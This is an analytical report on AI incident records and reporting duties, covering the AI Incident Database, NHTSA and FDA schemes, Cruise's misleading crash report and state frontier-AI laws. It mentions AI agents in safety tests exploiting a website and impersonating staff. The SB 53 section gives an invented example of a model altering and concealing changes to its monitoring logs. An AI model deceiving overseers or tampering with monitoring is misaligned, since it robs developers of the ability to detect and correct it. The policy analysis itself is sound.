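In April 2026 Abraham and colleagues, including the AI Incident Database's founder, McGregor, tested how much the database reveals about risk, and it mostly failed the test. They chose automated vehicles in California as the test case because a compulsory record also exists there. Companies testing the vehicles must report collisions and mileage to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

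The study compared monthly figures from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had between 0 and 4 vehicle incidents a month, and the DMV recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. The paper calls this period 85 months, but those dates span 74. It also says that every month had at least one collision, which doesn't fit a minimum of 0. The study had 793 collision reports in all. The database held 75 vehicle incidents going back to July 2014, including some from outside California.

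A low count could still be useful if it rose and fell with the official one. But the correlation between the two series was only r = 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Changes in the database's count therefore account for about 1.5% of the variation in collisions. Slow reporting doesn't explain the mismatch. Allowing for a two-month delay raised the correlation to just 0.199, and no shift of up to six months in either direction produced a correlation distinguishable from chance.

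They also asked whether the database could show what stage a danger had reached. They defined six phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", modelled on those that health agencies use for epidemics. They assigned each month a phase based on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Random labels in the same proportions would have matched in 9.7%.

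Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, so the database was almost no help in identifying the official phase. This is partly because the database contains so few incidents. It had none in 54% of the months, so those months fell into a "no evidenced occurrence" phase that no month of the DMV data could match. But agreement was not much better in the other months. Those in the database's most common remaining phase were spread almost evenly across the five phases in the official data.

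An algorithm then identified dates when the typical monthly level changed. It found five in the DMV data (April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024) and three in the database, of which only February 2021 and November 2024 matched. According to the paper, the changes missing from the database probably reflect altered testing during the pandemic and the suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

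The August 2023 change came two months before Cruise stopped operating, so that explanation fits only loosely. Cruise's own collision reports are more convincing, because they fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Vehicle incidents in the database rose slightly in the six months after the suspension. The authors attribute the rise to a burst of press coverage, though it was small enough to be chance. The database gave no sign that collisions had dropped.

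The comparison is somewhat unfair because the two sources cover different events. The database's editors accept incidents from anywhere, and the 75 include cases involving driver-assistance systems and a dispute over how Tesla described its software. California's reports cover collisions involving test vehicles in that state. The two series would differ even if journalists reported every crash. A fairer test would use only Californian collisions from both sources.

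California's mileage data also allow incidents to be measured per mile driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in the state while the database gained 39 vehicle incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was roughly flat, and the rate per mile drifted down. The paper suggests that more driving, rather than more danger per mile, explains the number of incidents. The evidence for a falling rate is weak, because a drift at least that large would appear about 27% of the time if there were no real trend.

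The paper also notes, while urging caution, that 1.67 is comparable to the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The similarity should not count as evidence, because the 39 incidents include only those that attracted public attention, and some happened outside California.

Even the severity ratings were of little use, because they covered only the effect on national security. None of the 75 incidents had the top rating, although they included fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018.

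### What expert readers can add

Abraham and colleagues argue that well-informed people can still learn something from the database. They tried reading the reports as specialists would if the DMV data didn't exist. They left out Tesla's cars, which had human supervision, and picked out three events: the first incident involving a Waymo robotaxi in February 2016, a Cruise crash that injured several people in June 2022, and the October 2023 accident that ended Cruise's operations. They say these events identify two of the most important changes in the official data.

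This is more a demonstration than a test, because the readers were the paper's own authors, who had already seen the official results. The match is also approximate, since the nearest changes in the DMV data came six months before the June 2022 crash and two months before the October 2023 accident. The readers also assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so they attributed changes in the number of incidents to changes in the amount of driving. An expert who starts from that assumption can notice that Cruise arrived and left, but not that its cars became less safe. The paper accepts that this reading detects changes in deployment and not in the underlying risk.

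Deepfakes, the study's second case, have no official count to check against. The database held 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the study estimated how available the tools were from the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention. After these adjustments, the level of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. The unadjusted count didn't surge until 2023.

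The paper treats this finding as reliable enough to inform a diagnosis because it appears under many statistical settings. But all those settings use the same records, and the broader approach had just failed in the one case where it could be checked. A more detailed version of the paper's analysis also weakens the claim of a lasting rise. It puts the main increase in January 2023, and from February to September 2025 the adjusted level falls back almost to its historical average, even though the raw count in those months averaged 13.2 incidents, the highest in the data. Whether deepfake incidents appear to be at a record high or close to normal therefore depends on how much of the increase one attributes to wider use and publicity.

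It is unclear from the data how much publicity affects the number of recorded incidents. A rise of one standard deviation in Google searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

Journalists tend to want a firmer answer. Early in 2026 Atherton wrote in a roundup that deepfake-enabled fraud "is now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues cite the episode as a reason to make such statements more carefully. In his own article two months later, McGregor lists the Guardian's report among the database's achievements.

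### Which failures become public

Besides the bias towards dramatic events and English-language coverage, Atherton and McGregor expect the database to contain too many incidents from wealthy countries and prominent companies. They expect too few incidents that affect marginalised groups, happen inside private organisations or look like ordinary administration. They don't estimate the size of any of these biases.

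The Kosovo research gives some idea of the geographical gap. One editor, searching local coverage in one small country, added at least 15 incidents, many of which had received little or no attention abroad. Similar searches elsewhere would probably turn up many more. The OECD's monitor partly corrects for country bias by ranking news outlets within their own country. But that ranking only determines which articles the software uses to describe an event, so it can't help with events that no outlet in Event Registry covers.

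Comparisons between companies are also risky. A company may have a high incident count because it sells many products, or because editors readily attach its name to incidents. Merging two versions of a company's name can change its total without any new incident. Editors are not allowed to guess who made a tool when the sources don't say. This rule is sensible, but it probably lowers the counts of developers whose products are hard to recognise. For example, reporters usually name the chatbot in a story but often don't know what software was used to make a fake video.

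Whether an incident is recorded also depends on the type of harm. Of the 148 incidents that editors added from May to July 2026, 27 concerned scams and impersonation, 25 concerned political influence, and 19 concerned errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records. Only five concerned employment, pricing and profiling. Much of the difference between 19 and five probably arises because courts publish their decisions about invented citations, while a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn that one was involved.

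### What the databases did first

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020, several years before the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 created duties to report the most serious cases. McGregor describes it as the first comprehensive collection of real-world AI harms. He says it helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework, which prompted the standards bodies ETSI and ISO to start work on incident standards. Researchers can download the whole database, and its editors save the text of each source, so the evidence survives if the original page disappears. The MIT tracker depends on the database, and MIT reports that the 2026 World Disasters Report used the tracker's results.

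Volunteers and outside editors can also record events that nobody has a duty to report. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, disclosed that AI agents had tried to exploit weaknesses in its website and had impersonated its staff. The agents were taking part in safety tests run by another firm, Trajectory Labs. The event became Incident 1828, which anyone can now read about. Epoch AI didn't name the models because it hadn't independently verified which ones were involved, so nobody can use the entry to compare developers.

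## Reporting duties for automated vehicles and AI medical devices

The AI Incident Database failed to match California's collision counts, which exist because the state makes companies report collisions. Two US federal agencies run larger compulsory schemes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has collected crash reports on automated driving since 2021. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices for decades, and hundreds of the devices it has authorised use AI. Companies have had years to adjust to both duties, so the results are a fair guide to what compulsory reporting produces.

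### What the federal crash order requires

NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 in June 2021 under its existing power to order any person to file reports. Bommasani and colleagues think regulators of frontier AI might likewise be able to use their existing powers to act on incident reports.

The order applies to 106 named manufacturers and operators and covers two kinds of technology. A self-driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and sets these deadlines:

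| Result of the crash | Self-driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away | Five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Middle of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or crashed alone | Middle of the next month | No report |
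| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| Near miss | No report | No report |

A crash counts as reportable if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Without this window, a crash would go unreported if the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash, whether or not it has verified the facts. A late, incomplete or false report can cost the company $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

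Earlier versions of NHTSA's Standing General Order required more reporting. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) says that the 2023 amendment introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and kept the one-day deadline for the most serious. The 2025 version abolished the one-day deadline. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed away, and of minor bumps in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car. A fall in the number of reports after June 2025 is therefore not by itself evidence of safer cars.

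The order remains in force in late 2026 and runs until April 2028. Federal approval for the paperwork lasted three years from March 2023, and in May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to reinstate that approval. The request, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), leaves the order unchanged, although commenters proposed changes, and mentions a plan to make it a permanent regulation.

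NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets and updates them monthly. Each entry gives the company, model and month, and describes the road, the damage and what the car hit. The three items that would help most in finding the cause of a crash are the only ones companies may ask NHTSA to withhold as confidential business information: the version of the automation software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

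### Investigations, recalls and crash rates

The reports have helped NHTSA find defects. The agency says reports on driver assistance alone have informed numerous investigations. In its largest, into Tesla's Autopilot, it reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because the data were inadequate or Autopilot seemed not to be involved, and grouped the other 467 by pattern, such as crashes into obstacles that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the system's checks on drivers' attention. NHTSA opened a second investigation in April 2024 into whether the fix had worked, because updated cars were still crashing.

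Minor crashes can be informative too. In May 2025 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled 1,212 cars after a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Nobody was injured, but together the collisions pointed to a weakness in the software. The current thresholds would still cover most of them, because companies must report any collision between a self-driving car and an object, however small the damage. Crashes caused by a similar weakness in a driver-assistance system could go unreported until one sent somebody to hospital or set off an airbag.

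In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device that owners add to their own cars. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the cars in these crashes had run into stopped vehicles. Comma.ai is one of the 106 companies named in the order.

Crash rates are harder to obtain, because the order doesn't require companies to report mileage. NHTSA lists this among the data's limitations on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Waymo publishes its own mileage, however, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines it with the crashes Waymo reported under the order. The paper estimates that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death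 than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

The researchers work for Waymo, so outside checks on the calculation matter. Anyone can compare Waymo's list of crashes with NHTSA's, and Waymo faces penalties if it leaves one out. The mileage is the company's own figure. The human benchmark is an estimate based on police records, which miss many minor collisions, so the comparison is more reliable for serious injuries than for small ones. The result is still far better evidence than a count of press reports, and it exists because Waymo was required to report its crashes and chose to publish its mileage.

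NHTSA has refused to require companies to report mileage, the denominator for crash rates. It describes its crash-reporting order as an early-warning system, not a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. It also objects to adding to the burden on companies, which it estimates already spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, or about 175 hours each. Reporting mileage by road type and weather would add noticeably to that, but reporting one monthly total for each self-driving fleet would not. For driver-assistance cars, which private owners drive, even a total would require manufacturers to collect usage data that some may not have.

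The burden argument is stronger for near misses, which NHTSA also declined to collect. A self-driving car may brake hard to avoid something many times a day, and somebody would have to decide which of those events to report. But because the order covers only crashes, a company doesn't have to report a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without touching anything, unless the obstruction contributes to somebody else's collision. NHTSA has to learn of these obstructions elsewhere. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of the agency told companies in July to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles.

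### Cruise's incomplete account

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the day after the crash, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. In those meetings, staff played a video of the crash without mentioning the dragging, and poor internet connections sometimes kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's crash report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

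California's DMV said another government agency had told it that the car had moved again, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

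The fines come to about $2.1 million, which is little for a company that was losing more than that every day. The suspension was the real penalty. An accurate report could have led to a suspension too, so a company might be tempted to leave something out. In the terms of the testing model, the risk of creating the record was the possible loss of the whole business. No plausible fine for a bad report could outweigh that risk, but a high chance of being caught could.

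Cruise was caught because several agencies had received accounts of the same event and could compare them, and because a complete video existed. Anyone who had only the written report would have had no reason to doubt it. NHTSA says it checks companies' reports against police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, but in 2026 it rejected suggestions for independent verification, partly because it would slow reporting. Delay is a reasonable objection to checking every report before a company files it, but not to checking a random sample afterwards.

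### Crashes that the manufacturer doesn't know about

When NHTSA published its first ten months of data in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported driver-assistance crashes. Tesla had many cars with these systems on the road and could collect crash data from them remotely. Both raised its count, which many people took as a safety ranking. A manufacturer that can't collect data remotely may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on.

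Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes. If one detects 90 of them through its data connection and the other learns of only 20 from customers, the first will look four and a half times as dangerous. These numbers are invented, but real differences can be large. Ford's BlueCruise system was in use in two fatal crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. According to comments to NHTSA by Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when federal investigators contacted the company. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but the programme didn't transmit signs of a crash such as an airbag deployment.

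Tesla also fails to detect some crashes involving its cars. When NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation, it noted that Tesla's data connection mostly registered crashes in which an airbag or similar device had fired, and that airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported US crashes.

Consumer Reports faults the order's definition of notice and wants manufacturers to have a duty to find and report crashes if they are technically able to monitor their cars. NHTSA replied that notice already includes information from any source, in any form. This is true, but it doesn't address the complaint, which is about information that never reaches the company. According to the agency's own data page, a company must update a report if it receives new information but doesn't have to seek more.

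A manufacturer could still avoid a duty based on technical ability by building cars that transmit less. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Ford crashes but can't issue regulations, recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that meets the order's reporting criteria. Every company would then have the information, but the requirement wouldn't cover the millions of cars already on the road.

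Even a manufacturer that has crash data may report it late. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) announced an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more before Tesla reported them. The rules at the time required most reports within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. Tesla had sent many of the late reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. It attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. Such delays make recent months look safer than they were until the late reports are added.

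Tesla has also routinely claimed confidentiality for its written accounts of driver-assistance crashes. The public can then see the model and month of a fatal Tesla crash, but not what the car did. If the software version is also redacted, it may be impossible to tell which product was involved. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported on three deaths newly identified in federal records. As the headline indicates, the system might have been either Autopilot or the more capable Full Self-Driving.

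NHTSA can read the full text, so the redactions harm researchers and the public more than the regulator. The agency tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow, but it has to treat the text as confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely if ever be confidential. That seems right for a description of what the car did, which any bystander could have filmed. A company has a better case for protecting an explanation of how its software reached a decision, but it can bracket that part as confidential and leave the rest public.

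### California's disengagement counts

California has collected its own data since 2014. Companies must report any testing collision within ten days. Once a year, they must also report their test mileage and disengagements, which are occasions when the technology failed or the human test driver had to take over for safety.

The mileage is the most useful part of the reports, but it covers only testing. The reports leave out miles driven in commercial service under a different permit, which is when the cars begin to carry the public in large numbers.

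Disengagements got far more attention. They looked like the near-miss data that other schemes lack, and journalists ranked companies each year by miles per disengagement. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came first with one disengagement every 18,050 miles, ahead of Waymo with one every 13,219 miles. Baidu's figure for the previous year was about 206 miles, so its cars had apparently improved almost 90-fold in a year.

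A more likely explanation is that companies can easily change the measure without changing the car. Baidu's 2019 figure rests on six disengagements in 108,300 miles, so a few decisions about what to count could have changed it substantially. Each company decides whether a takeover was necessary for safety. One company can replay the event in a simulation and leave it out if the car would have managed alone, while a competitor reports every takeover. Companies also choose where to test. A car on an empty suburban road will need less help than one in central San Francisco, even if its software is worse.

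The ranking also gave companies an incentive to tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over, since each takeover could make the company look bad in a public table. Waiting could make testing more dangerous, because early takeovers prevent accidents. California published the takeover counts with each company's name attached, whereas NASA removes identifying details from pilots' reports.

Collisions are harder than disengagements to exclude from reports through a narrow definition, because another driver, a passenger or a police officer often knows about the crash, and the car is damaged. This is probably the main reason researchers still use collision reports but have largely stopped using disengagements to measure safety.

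### AI devices in the FDA's database

The FDA's main database of medical device reports is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

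The FDA's reporting duty is broader than NHTSA's because its rule on malfunctions covers some near misses. In *More than Algorithms*, Lyell, Wang, Coiera and Magrabi (2023) read 266 reports on machine-learning devices filed between 2015 and October 2021. Of these, 16% described actual harm, 66% described hazards that could have led to harm, and 4% described near misses in which somebody had intervened.

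Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor-quality images, contributed to 82% of the reported events. Mistakes in how people used the devices made up only 7%, but were about four times as likely to cause harm as faults in the device. The reports can therefore provide evidence about causes, including that failures often begin outside the algorithm.

*A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen, Stern and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the MAUDE database works for monitoring AI devices in general. The study matched the FDA's list of authorised AI devices to the reports in MAUDE and found 943 reports for 823 devices from 2010 to 2023, an average of just over one report per device in 14 years. A handful of products, including a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for nearly all the reports, and most of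 the devices had none.

A device with no reports may be safe, little used, or prone to errors that nobody notices or attributes to it. These cases look the same in the MAUDE database because it doesn't record how many patients each device has served, and the FDA warns against using it to calculate rates. Many reports on one product don't show that its AI is dangerous either, because the fault may lie elsewhere, such as in a bad test strip that makes a glucose monitor give a false reading.

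Reports on AI medical devices often contain too little information to tell whether the AI played a part in the problem. Handley, Krevat, Fong and Ratwani (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports*, reviewed 429 reports on AI devices. They judged that 108 might involve the AI and 148 had too little information to decide. The share of reports in which AI may have played a part could therefore be between 25% and 60%. Babic and colleagues also found many reports with basic fields missing.

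Recalls have affected many more AI medical devices than the handful that dominate MAUDE. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found that 60 of them had been the subject of 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. A manufacturer can recall a faulty device even if no patient has been harmed, so the two sources needn't agree, but the difference suggests that a low number of reports doesn't reliably indicate a low number of faults.

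### Errors that never become events

The form that companies fill in is designed for an event that happened to a particular patient at a particular time, but many AI errors don't fit that description. Babic and colleagues describe two problems that can't be seen in a single case. A device's accuracy can decline because the patients, or the relationship between symptoms and disease, have changed since training. A device can also give very different answers for two nearly identical patients.

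A hypothetical device flags brain scans that show signs of bleeding. A hospital sends it 10,000 scans a year, of which 100 show a bleed, and it misses 5. Then the hospital replaces its scanner, the images change slightly, and the device starts to miss 15 a year. A radiologist still looks at every scan and catches most of the misses. The patients whose bleeds go undetected get worse, as patients with bleeds often do. Nobody notices a malfunction, because the device still gives an answer for every scan and any single miss could be an ordinary mistake. The hospital would have to compare a year of outputs with a year of diagnoses to discover that misses have tripled.

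An AI tool can fail many times without giving doctors a reason to suspect it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, and the tool missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. The records company Epic, which made the tool, had no duty to report such misses because it wasn't an FDA-authorised device. Even if Epic had had that duty, it is hard to see what a report would have contained. The tool had given no alert, as with most patients, so the doctors treating a particular patient had no reason to think about it.

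Getting reports from more people would help only a little. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which healthcare providers' reports were the most useful for finding new incidents, though reports from patients, families and hospital risk managers also revealed some. Any of these people can report a burn or a broken pump, but none of them can see that an algorithm gave the wrong score to a patient elsewhere in the hospital.

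### Why the vehicle data are stronger

Vehicle crashes leave evidence outside the company, which improves crash records more than the wording of either reporting duty does. Police reports, dashcam footage and insurance claims make it risky for a company to omit a crash from its reports, and Cruise was caught in much this way. A patient's medical record could provide the same kind of check on a diagnostic device, but it is private, and someone has to link it to the device's prediction.

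The reporting triggers also differ. Whether an airbag deployed is a question of fact that needs no legal interpretation, but a medical device manufacturer is the first to judge whether its device "may have caused or contributed to" an injury. The evidence from California supports the same distinction within a single industry, since companies had little room to interpret what counted as a collision and a lot of room to interpret what counted as a disengagement.

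Vehicle reports can also be converted into rates using mileage, but only where California requires companies to report it or a company volunteers it. The FDA could ask for a similar measure of use, such as the number of scans a device has processed, which the software could often count automatically. The 943 reports could then be converted into rates, though these would still be too low if most errors went unnoticed.

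The medical rule handles near misses better because it requires a report of a dangerous malfunction before it hurts anybody. It works best for devices that fail visibly. For a device that fails by giving a plausible wrong answer, the closest equivalent to a crash report is a regular comparison of its predictions with patients' later outcomes. Wong and colleagues could count the missed cases only because the hospital had kept both the tool's scores and the diagnoses.

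## What AI laws in the EU and US states require companies to report

Vehicle and device makers have reported failures to American regulators for years. The developers of the most capable AI models have had a similar duty only since January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. Similar laws in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act sets separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models.

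### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report critical safety incidents. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Somebody accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury. (The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds.)
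- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such behaviour don't count.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Investors'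 losses on their shares don't count as property damage.

Three of the four categories therefore require harm, and the catastrophic category requires a lot of it. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have to tell California only if somebody was hurt or a catastrophe followed. On the natural reading of the law, a developer also wouldn't have to report an autonomous cyberattack by its model that caused $900 million in damage but injured nobody, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

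Only the deception category covers near misses. It applies only when a model deceives its developer, so lying to a customer or an outside evaluator doesn't count. The episode must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge whether it does.

The exception for tests is sensible because a company that had to report every deception it provoked on purpose could avoid reports by running fewer tests, as the economic models of disclosure predict. But the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception. If a model deceives its developer during an ordinary test of coding ability, the company may have to report it, which gives the company a small reason not to examine the logs of ordinary tests closely.

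Lawmakers in both California and New York began with broader definitions of an incident. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, changes to SB 53 narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". New York narrowed its definition after passing the law. The first version, preserved in Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*, covered the theft or escape of a model's weights, unauthorised use of a model, a critical failure of its controls, and autonomous behaviour that no user had asked for. An event counted even if it hurt nobody, provided it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it uses California's four categories. Illinois adopted them too.

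SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes the theft of a model's weights if it damages property, even if nobody is injured.

### Deadlines, recipients and contents

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set different reporting deadlines and recipients from California's.

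| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
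| First annual summary due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

In all three states, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The event that starts the reporting period may matter more than the period's length. A company in California could argue that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition. That argument is harder to make in New York and Illinois, where knowing the relevant facts is enough to start the period. In all three states, the period doesn't start for a company that hasn't noticed anything.

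The report itself is short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and the states' reporting forms must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of the model. An invented example shows how little this can be:

> On 3 March, one of our models altered the logs that our engineers use to monitor it and concealed the change. The incident qualifies because the model used deception to subvert our monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident involved internal use of the model.

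That seems to satisfy all three laws, though it has fewer fields than a federal crash report on a minor robotaxi collision. It omits which model was involved, what task it had, how often it had done the same thing before, how many other copies were running, and what the company changed afterwards.

In all three states, a company that learns more after filing its report may amend it but doesn't have to. The laws don't explicitly require the company to investigate the cause or preserve the logs. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office consider rules that would require further information after an incident.

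### Weak penalties and few checks

California, New York and Illinois require all frontier developers to report, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could have to pay it. The federal crash-reporting order for vehicles allows penalties more than 100 times as large. If a developer thinks it has a 30% chance of being caught, the expected fine for hiding a first incident is at most $300,000, and a single bad news story could cost far more. Getting caught would also damage the company's reputation and could lead to other charges, as happened to Cruise, so the fine is only a small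 part of the deterrent.

A company that doesn't comply may also be unlikely to get caught. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistle-blowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A model that deceives its developer on the company's own servers doesn't leave evidence outside the company the way a car crash does.

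New York and Illinois have done more than California to prepare for enforcement. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and the state's new office has begun to register large developers. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to MoFo's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, an auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied with the section of the law on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would check whether the company has and follows a procedure for identifying incidents, but not necessarily whether it reported them all.

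### What California keeps confidential

Developers and members of the public can submit incident reports through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Large developers also use the portal to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These cover a period that outsiders can't observe, when a company is using a new model for its own work but hasn't released it. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses, though in New York and Illinois the authority must approve any other schedule.

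These summaries can be valuable because the state receives them even if nothing has gone wrong. But SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise "any assessment" without setting a minimum standard for one. The developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses internal use, and a company with a vague framework can therefore send vague summaries. Arnold and Llerena warn about this weakness in duties that depend on a company's own risk assessment.

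Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, and the exemption has no end date. The legislature justified it by saying the documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This reason is convincing while a weakness remains unfixed, since a public description could help an attacker, but it is less convincing years after the company has fixed it. By contrast, NHTSA publishes most of each crash report.

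Officials can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. New York's office can send them to "other governmental entities", which seems to include other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Comparing reports could help states catch omissions, as it did with Cruise.

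The public will have to rely on an annual summary. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. California's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August 2026. No official count of the incident reports received so far appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the state has received any.

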